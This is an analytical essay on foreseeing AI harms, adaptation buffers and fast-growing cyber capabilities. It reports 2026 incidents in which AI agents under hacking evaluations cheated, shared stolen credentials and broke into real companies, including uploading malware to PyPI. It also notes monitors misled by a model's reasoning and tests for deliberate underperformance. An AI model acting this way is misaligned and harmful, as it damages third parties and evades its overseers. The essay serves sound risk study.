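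Companies have begun to try voluntary delays, though so far for different reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation and said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. The company was also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at about 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability and let a regulator extend it. He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable.

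Researchers can study a new model in fourteen days, but a hospital could hardly complete a purchase order in that time. The conditions for moving ahead also concern whether the companies can monitor their models and whether their security and alignment are good enough, not whether the water system or the health service is ready. A limit designed to let outside defenses catch up would need a condition about their readiness, for example that most hospitals can install an urgent fix within a week, and somebody with the authority to decide whether it has been met.

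## Whether kinds of harm can be foreseen when particular harms cannot

People who want to build defenses against AI and people who want to delay AI until those defenses exist both need to know what the defenses are for. Most of them rely on the claim that people can foresee kinds of harm even when they can't foresee particular harms. More precisely, people can list a few mechanisms of harm before a capability spreads, and most of the serious damage will later come through one of them, even though nobody could have predicted the date, the victim or the method. The claim fails if the worst damage comes from something nobody listed, or if the list is so vague that any harm would fit it.

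### Predicting an outcome without the details

Eliezer Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain how someone can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Anyone who could predict all of a grandmaster's moves would play as well as the grandmaster, but a beginner can easily predict that the grandmaster will beat her. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, without using any information about their moves. A player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99.

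The chess analogy shows that a forecast can be reliable without being detailed, but it is of limited use to a defender. Elo ratings are based on many finished games under fixed rules, and nobody has a comparable record of contests between AI systems and water companies. Knowing that she will lose also doesn't help the weaker player decide which piece to protect.

Negligence law is closer to a defender's problem, because judges decide which dangers a careful person would have guarded against. In 1951 the crew of the ship Wagon Mound let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, floating cotton waste caught fire, and the wharf burned. Ten years later the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire. On the evidence in that case, the company could have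 foreseen that oil would foul the wharf but not that furnace oil would burn on open water.

In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin vapor exploded, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. Under these two decisions, a careless person is liable for the kind of damage she could foresee, even if it happens in an unforeseeable way.

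Judges still have to decide how broad a "kind" is. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964), a worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. The cover reacted with the liquid, which nobody had known it could do, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because it could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. If the judges had called the kind of damage "burns", as in Hughes, the employer would presumably have lost.

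### One defense for the whole category

Anyone listing AI harms has to decide how broad each category should be. "Something will go wrong with computers" is almost certainly true but too vague to help anyone prepare, while "a criminal will stop the pumps at this waterworks in March" would be very useful but is almost certain to be wrong. A reasonable test is whether one defense covers every harm in the category, including those nobody has thought of. Few categories will pass perfectly, but a defense that covers nine-tenths of the expected damage is still well worth having.

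Masks can protect people from an airborne pathogen that nobody foresaw. The filter in a good respirator catches at least 95% of airborne particles of the size that is hardest to catch, whatever they carry, while a vaccine usually has to match a particular pathogen or family of pathogens. But masks work badly if people wear them loosely, and they don't protect against cholera in drinking water or dengue from mosquitoes. The kind of harm that masks let people prepare for is therefore airborne disease, which leaves out some engineered diseases and includes natural epidemics.

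The category "cyberattacks" fails the test because the attacks in it share little except that they involve computers. Hospitals could have kept WannaCry out by promptly installing a Windows update, but the first victims of NotPetya got the malware through an update to their accounting software. Neither better patching nor caution about updates would stop a criminal who imitates a manager's voice on the phone.

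A narrower category, attacks that destroy or lock up data, is much more useful for planning defenses, because a copy that the attacker can't reach helps regardless of how the attacker got in. The NotPetya malware wiped the records that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network everywhere except in Ghana, where a power cut happened to have disconnected one server, and Maersk rebuilt the network from that copy. Backups would not have helped Hugging Face, since the OpenAI models that broke in took credentials and copied files without destroying them. Useful categories tend to describe what happens to the victim or a step that every attacker must take, because attackers can change their methods more easily than either of those.

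### A list from 2018

Early lists of AI harms are now old enough to check against what has happened since. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, or by early 2023. Its 26 authors called their scenarios illustrations and expected people to invent malicious uses they had not foreseen.

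Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would reduce the labor attacks require. A criminal could send a million crude emails with little work, or a few convincing ones with a lot of work. They expected AI to weaken this trade-off, so that more people could carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more victims. They also expected some attacks that no human could perform, such as imitating a particular person's voice almost perfectly.

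| Expected in 2018 | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized deception and imitated voices | Criminals use AI voices to pose as officials and relatives | Came true |
| Software that finds and exploits flaws by itself | AI agents exploited unknown flaws at Hugging Face | Came true, but after the five years |
| Automated surveillance of dissent | Police in China's Xinjiang region were already using software to flag people for investigation in 2018 | True when written |
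| Terrorist attacks with autonomous drones and robots | Small drones changed warfare, but mainly in the hands of armies and with human pilots | Right about the weapon, mostly wrong about who would use it |
| Fake video and targeted propaganda that distort politics | Fakes became common, but researchers found little effect on elections | Overrated |

The prediction about imitating voices came true quickly. In 2019 a criminal reportedly used an AI imitation of a chief executive to get about $240,000 from a British energy company. The predictions about hacking took longer. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of attackers using AI, though they cited a survey in which 62% of people at a security conference expected it within a year. By July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) was advising policymakers to treat attackers' use of AI as a "baseline assumption". It thought the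 more important questions were how much AI adds to an attack and what damage results, but it found the evidence on both poor. It is therefore much harder to check a forecast that attackers would do more harm with AI than a forecast that they would use it.

The largest omission from the scenarios is engineered disease, which is now among the misuses that specialists fear most and which Amodei himself has made central to his warnings. The fake-video scenarios involve heads of state and leave out the fake intimate images of private citizens that were already spreading online in late 2017. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out mass unemployment and races between developers, calling them real and urgent but outside their scope. Narrowing the scope was a sensible way to finish a paper, but anyone who used the paper as a complete list of what to prepare for would have missed most structural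 harm.

### The 2024 elections

Many people expected AI fakes to damage the national elections that dozens of countries held in 2024. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls were a kind of harm on the 2018 list, and they cost very little to produce.

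AI-generated disinformation did much less damage in the 2024 elections than people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns had used AI to translate a speech, for example. In most of the deceptive cases, someone could have cheaply made equally misleading content without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result.

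The forecasters were right that lies would become easier to make. But making them was already easy, since anyone can put a false caption on a real photograph. A propagandist still has to reach people and persuade them, and most people who share a political falsehood already want to believe it. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a campaign of manipulation on TikTok, but that campaign seems to have relied mainly on coordinated accounts and paid influencers.

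Brundage and colleagues did better with their less dramatic forecast that convincing forgeries would make it easier to deny genuine evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. This kind of harm is hard to count because it involves no actual forgery.

Studies like these can't rule out small effects, which could decide a close election, and they tested 2024 models. But they show that people can correctly foresee a kind of harm and still badly misjudge its size. Unlike the later MIT survey, the 2018 list and its successors didn't give probabilities, so we can't measure exactly how overconfident anyone was.

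### A list from 2021, and what it missed about chatbots

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind. The paper marked each risk as "observed" if it had already appeared or "anticipated" if it still needed evidence. It deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away.

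Several of the anticipated risks were familiar crimes or mistakes by 2026. Weidinger and colleagues expected models to keep up a scam over several rounds of messages, which earlier automated scams could rarely do, and to help write malicious code. They also warned that people would act on false legal or medical information. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. If anything, Weidinger and colleagues underestimated the risk from code. They described tools that might produce simple programs with less and less human help, and five years later AI agents were breaking into companies.

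The researchers were less successful at foreseeing harm to public debate. They thought the biggest disinformation risk was arguably that models would create false majorities, as when automated comments flooded a US government consultation on internet rules in 2017. By early 2026, there was still little evidence of widespread political manipulation with AI. In the same paper, they were unsure whether propagandists would have any reason to prefer language models to simpler methods, and that caution has held up better.

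Weidinger and colleagues foresaw some of the effects chatbots would have on their users. They described people who would treat a chatbot as human, tell it private things, trust it blindly or ask it for psychotherapy, and they mentioned addictive applications and excessive use. This covers dependence, though only as an anticipated risk, and they said little about how severe it could be. The psychological harm they named was disappointment, and they did not describe users who would become deluded.

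In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, because any population that large includes some people with psychosis. But in several cases that reached the courts or the press, people had spent weeks talking to a chatbot that agreed with them as their beliefs became less connected to reality.

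Weidinger and colleagues mainly considered falsehoods that start with the model and mislead the user. In a delusion, the falsehood often starts with the user, and the model confirms it because training on human approval can teach a model to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. A defense designed for overreliance would have done little against such delusions. The usual proposal was to remind users they were talking to a machine, but the paper cites research in which people responded socially to chatbots they knew were not human. "Harm from trusting a chatbot" is therefore too broad a category for a single defense.

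Other people had seen that chatbots might induce delusions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote a decade later that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", meaning the belief that the program understood them. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a medical journal whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. DeepMind's list drew on computer science, linguistics and social science, and a psychiatrist might well have added delusions to it.

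### Models that entered real companies

The 2026 cases in which AI models broke into companies during tests had an unforeseen cause, but the kind of harm had been foreseen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose safety team fears that its newest model will soon hack its way out of the secure research network. In this scenario, competition has pushed the company to let the model automate AI research, and testers can't tell whether the model is planning to deceive them.

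The real events had a more trivial origin, a hacking test called ExploitGym that OpenAI's models were taking. OpenAI found afterwards that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service for installing software. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' computers. Most already had the secret answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, but many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed it did.

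Anthropic's models got out by a different route. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found by searching 141,006 test runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests had left them connected. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. By late July Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

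*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions there. Models have therefore gained unauthorized access to real systems by breaking through a barrier, by using a connection someone left open by mistake, and by using one that testers provided on purpose. A stronger barrier might have prevented the first, and checking the connection would have prevented the second, but neither would have helped with the third.

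Monitoring that can stop a model mid-run covers more of the category. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behavior. But even a defense that looks general can share a weakness with the system it monitors. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them as well.

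In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behavior. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned with bias, dismissing evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both problems before. Anthropic wrote that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, but it did not consider them a new kind of misalignment. Both statements can be true, as with the findings in Hughes. A company that runs a skilled hacking model without its usual safeguards can foresee a break-in, even if it would never have guessed that an impossible exam question would cause one.

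### Accidents that no list contains

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that what he called "normal accidents" were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, with too little slack to catch an error before it spreads. Safety devices don't eliminate these accidents, and can add new interactions to the system. So people who list failures one at a time will miss combinations of failures, however careful they are.

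OpenAI's incident fits this description well. It combined three unremarkable things: a service for installing software (Artifactory), a test with tasks that might be impossible, and training that had taught agents to cooperate. Together they produced a group of agents that shared stolen passwords. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Engineers rebuilt it, which wiped the message board the agents had built, but the people in charge of the repair didn't understand what the board had been for. Testing resumed, and the agents soon built another.

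Jackson applies Perrow's argument to AI agents, which companies are adding to systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. His four scenarios assume the same large benefits from AI and differ only in the damage, which he compares to fire.

| Scenario | The damage | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional small fires | Mostly local and cheap, with little spread | A large net benefit |
| Larger or more frequent fires | Long disruptions, some physical damage, and unrest over jobs | A small net benefit |
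| Wildfire | Frequent major disruption that spreads through industries and countries | A small net loss |
| Firestorm | Nearly catastrophic, with repeated damage from other people's accidents | A large net loss |

Jackson points out that in the two middle scenarios, even slightly better protection makes a big difference. Suppose AI brings a country benefits of $100 billion a year and damage of $95 billion, for a net gain of $5 billion. A rival with 5% less damage would gain $9.75 billion, almost twice as much. Even if the rival adopted AI three years later, its total gains would catch up a little over six years after the first country began. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real costs, and Jackson ignores how gains and losses are distributed within a country. Still, unlike most arguments for AI safety, this one gives governments a selfish reason to prepare.

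Jackson recommends protections he calls firebreaks. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces dozens of orders rather than thousands. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI agent can't touch. Data center operators can learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving system, so that they don't have to choose between letting it run and cutting off everyone.

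These measures pass the test of a single defense better than most entries on the older lists. A limit on orders works whether the agent has misread a number, received a malicious instruction or copied another agent's mistake. Perrow's argument is a strong objection to lists of causes but a much weaker one to categories that describe how damage spreads. People can also imagine some interactions in advance. In a 2018 scenario by Brundage and colleagues, software companies stop a ransomware epidemic by having computers attack infected machines, but the attacks disable millions more devices and cause heating and lighting to fail.

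Someone could also have seen OpenAI's incident coming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet. People had noticed parts of the accident as it developed, but nobody with the authority to halt the tests had put them together. A better response to these signs would have helped more than a longer list of possible harms.

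### Whether governments could respond

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises relevant to how much general capacity governments have to respond. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, between 15 and 20 senior officials per country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, the organizers introduced an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so that putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

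The officials lost time debating whether the run of cyberattacks was a national crisis, because they hadn't agreed on a threshold beforehand. Their agencies had never systematically assessed how exposed essential services were to such attacks, so they couldn't say which to protect first. The officials depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International negotiations were too slow to help. The officials also found specific advice to the most exposed organizations more useful than a general warning or silence.

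*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an American exercise that raised similar worries. In a scenario run four times, participants advised the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought the country's current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely. They also wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting by itself.

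General capacity may not fully replace foresight, because the right response can depend on who or what caused the harm. Restoring power is much the same job whoever cut it, but retaliating against China for an AI agent's actions could start a second, worse crisis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes accidents from adversaries. When automated systems accidentally set one another off, an automatic halt can break the chain, as it does on a stock exchange, and governments could install such halts now with little political difficulty. An AI system that resists control could adapt to an automatic halt, so officials would need a series of stronger measures, up to shutting down networks or power. They would also have to find any hidden copies of the system before restoring service.

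Gruetzemacher also argues for resilience because a leader who knows that hospitals can manage for two days without the internet is more likely to order a shutdown in time. Food stocks and backup power would help people survive the shutdown as well as the original harm.

Much of the missing preparation is administrative. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The European officials found the same gap a year later. In the 2024 scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees at the AI company don't know whom in the government to call. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, inspectors inside the companies, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

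A government could write some of those triggers without knowing what will cause the next crisis. It might decide, for instance, to convene its emergency committee whenever ten hospitals turn away ambulances because of computer failures, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. The drills need more thought, because officials who rehearse the same cyberattack every year will mainly get better at handling that attack. Organizers could keep the cause secret, change it each time, and occasionally choose one that no one has listed as a risk.

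## How much time there is between warning and widespread danger

Officials can hold a drill next month, but many other defenses take years to build. Whether there is time for them depends partly on Toner's adaptation buffer, which is the time between when somebody clearly forecasts a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. If the buffer is B months and a defense takes D months to design, fund and deploy, people who start on the day of the forecast will be vulnerable for D − B months, or not at all if D is smaller than B.

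Suppose a company develops a model that can break into hospital networks, and an open-weight model with the same ability comes out six months later, which is close to the lag researchers have measured recently. Hospitals that start preparing when they see the first model have six months before the open-weight model comes out. If testers see the ability coming a year earlier, and hospitals believe them and start preparing then, the hospitals have 18 months.

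| Defense | Vulnerable period with a 6-month buffer | Vulnerable period with an 18-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one year, such as training staff and adding monitoring software | 6 months | None, with 6 months to spare |
| Takes five years, such as replacing old scanners and control systems | 54 months | 42 months |

The extra year of warning is decisive for the one-year defense, and it also helps the five-year one, because most long programs protect some people before they are finished. If the five-year program reached hospitals one after another at a steady pace, the average hospital would be vulnerable for about 24 months with the short buffer and 15 months with the long one, a cut of about 40%. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because real programs tend to start slowly and protect nobody while managers are still raising money.

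Both dates in the calculation are vague. "Widely available" can mean that anyone can buy supervised access to a model, download it, or run it at home. The warning date is unclear because a forecast is only useful if it persuades someone with a budget. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 about software that finds and exploits flaws by itself. Counting from then, the buffer was more than eight years, enough for the five-year defense. But few hospital boards would have replaced their computers because of a scenario in a paper.

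### How fast capabilities grow and spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. An analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already found tenfold annual growth, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's figure showed no sign of a slowdown by November.

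Estimated progress in hacking is somewhat slower. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at 5.7 months for models released since 2024, or slightly more than fourfold growth a year.

Attackers benefit from this progress once they can use it without supervision, so it also matters how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from February on short tests of particular skills, and matched a model from the previous November on simulated attacks against whole networks. This puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

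Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got different results. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and an average lag in cyber skills of six to seven months in October 2026. Because only AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, it is safer to assume a lag of around half a year than to rely on a trend. The true lag may be somewhat longer, since open-weight models tend to compare better on public tests than on private ones.

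If the length of tasks that AI models can handle grows tenfold a year, it grows about threefold in six months. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier can therefore handle tasks about a third as long as the best closed model can. This gives defenders who have the closed model a real advantage, but the open model could still cause harm.

Frontier capabilities take longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Many criminals will not need to wait, because they can already rent computers cheaply to run a large open model. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

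### Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed

The best-documented recent gap between warning and widespread danger began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find an unknown software flaw and turn it into a working attack (an exploit) without human help. The company withheld the model from commercial release and gave it to selected defenders in a program called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic explained in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. About 50 partners used the delay to look for flaws in important software.

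Which generally available model was the first comparable to Mythos Preview depends on the test. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers on April 23, 16 days after Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's table of release dates. AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. In May, however, Mythos Preview was still the only model to have completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, and it led the tests of building exploits. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed it on one of the exploit tests, ExploitBench, though OpenAI kept the model's strongest defensive abilities for vetted users.

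In June the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide (South China Morning Post, *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*). The government had lifted its order by July.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. When Z.ai announced it on August 14, the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic later ran the model on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026).

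| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected defenders | — |
| April 23 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to developers generally | 16 days |
| By July | GPT-5.6 passes Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | About 3 months |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| About August 28 | Z.ai's planned date for releasing the weights | Under 5 months |

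Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter controls, so its comparison needs some outside support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's broader index and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from August, that is the frontier of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up at building exploits before it caught up in cyber skills generally.

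For exploits, anybody who started preparing in April had a buffer of less than five months. Experts had expected longer. Anthropic had forecast that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. In July, the security executive Drew Dennison told SC Media that "Nothing open-weight is close to" Mythos Preview's ability to produce working exploits. GLM-5.3 came out the next month. AISI had been more careful, warning that its measured lag didn't predict how soon open models would match the April jumps.

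Criminals who download GLM-5.3 also face fewer obstacles than customers of a closed model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. In another test, a smaller version combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

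### Whether progress is gradual

People who think society can adapt often describe AI progress as incremental, which is fair for long-run averages across many tasks. The description is less reliable for a single dangerous skill, and defenders usually care about one skill at a time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system.

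Steady improvement can produce a jump like this through simple probability. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry. It completes the attack about 3% of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 32 is about 0.03. If its success rate at each step rises to 98%, it completes the attack about 52% of the time. Someone testing only single steps would see a modest gain and could miss how much the risk to the network had grown.

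Whether a gain looks gradual depends on what the researcher plots. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This counts equally against confident claims of sudden or smooth change.

Some gains in hacking ability don't require a new model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex longer to work on tasks it had failed raised the length of hacking task it could complete half the time from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's doubling time, a gain of this size would normally take about ten months. Dennison also found that the software directing a model to the parts of a program worth attacking made more difference than the choice of model. Toner had worried about gains of this kind, which leave hardly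 any time between warning and widespread danger because criminals may already have the model.

Parts of a capability can also spread at different times. The ability to recognize a flaw in code, for example, has always been more widespread than the ability to exploit one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which researchers showed eight models a piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it, including a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Mythos Preview's task was much harder, because it had to find the right piece of code and build the attack.

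Further training can also be quick. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from additional training. The two models came out about two months apart. A government that watched only for large new training runs would have missed these gains.

Outsiders also see progress late, because developers have stronger models than they have released. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On Anthropic's index of test results, an earlier estimate of 1.7 times rose to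 1.9 after METR added unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

If the doubling is real, a capability expected in two years at the old pace will arrive in one. But METR was unsure how to interpret its data. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Hacking can be checked this way too, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Much laboratory biology can't be, so the pace of progress in one field is a poor guide to the pace in the other.

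Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the famous charts suggest. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated. This evidence is important for predictions about jobs, because an employer needs a system that works nearly every time. It is less reassuring about crime, because if an attack costs $20 and succeeds one time in ten, a criminal can try it on a hundred companies.

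### How tests can lengthen the warning

People can gain time to prepare by forecasting the next capability sooner. A capability threshold is a test result, agreed in advance, at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding safeguards or warning hospitals. If the threshold is well below the dangerous level, reaching it gives them warning before the danger arrives.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the alarm is set at 10 hours, two doublings earlier. At METR's old pace of seven months per doubling, the alarm would come 14 months before the danger. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would come about seven months before, and the alarm would have to be set below three hours to restore the 14 months. If an open-weight version appears six months after the first dangerous model, the seven-month warning becomes a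 13-month buffer, which is barely enough for the one-year defense and far too little for the five-year one.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, and a hospital that has spent money on two may ignore the third. Imprecise measurement makes this worse. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) mentions an estimate for one model that ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the alarm had been set at 10 hours, nobody could have known whether that model had reached it. The top of the range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress at the current pace.

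Testers also run out of hard tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on AISI's timed tasks that the tasks could no longer properly measure their abilities. Replacing such tests is slow. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

How early a warning comes also depends on which skill is tested. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which Axios describes as a test of finding known flaws, but it built complete exploits in only 12% of its attempts on ExploitBench. A threshold based on CyberGym would have been crossed much earlier than one based on ExploitBench. CyberGym probably gives defenders the better warning, since a flaw must be found before it can be exploited. A model may also hide an ability if it suspects it is being tested. To check for this, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review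 GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

A warning adds time to prepare only if people outside the AI company hear it. If a developer tests a new model privately for three months before publishing the results, hospitals and water companies lose three months of preparation. Confidential warnings to the organizations most at risk could recover most of that time without slowing anyone's research.

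### Opposite conclusions from the same figures

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models preparation time, and people who favor resilience agree. They see half a year in which defenders can use better tools than most criminals have. Because this buffer is short, they want to begin before it opens and do the quick work first. But Toner was much less hopeful about very fast progress, and METR's figures are closer to that case.

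People who want to restrict or slow AI see the 54 months in the table above as a reason to delay the capability itself, because no plausible delay in releasing weights would cover a five-year program. thezvi concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that "We are running out of time", and mentions stopping the labs as one option.

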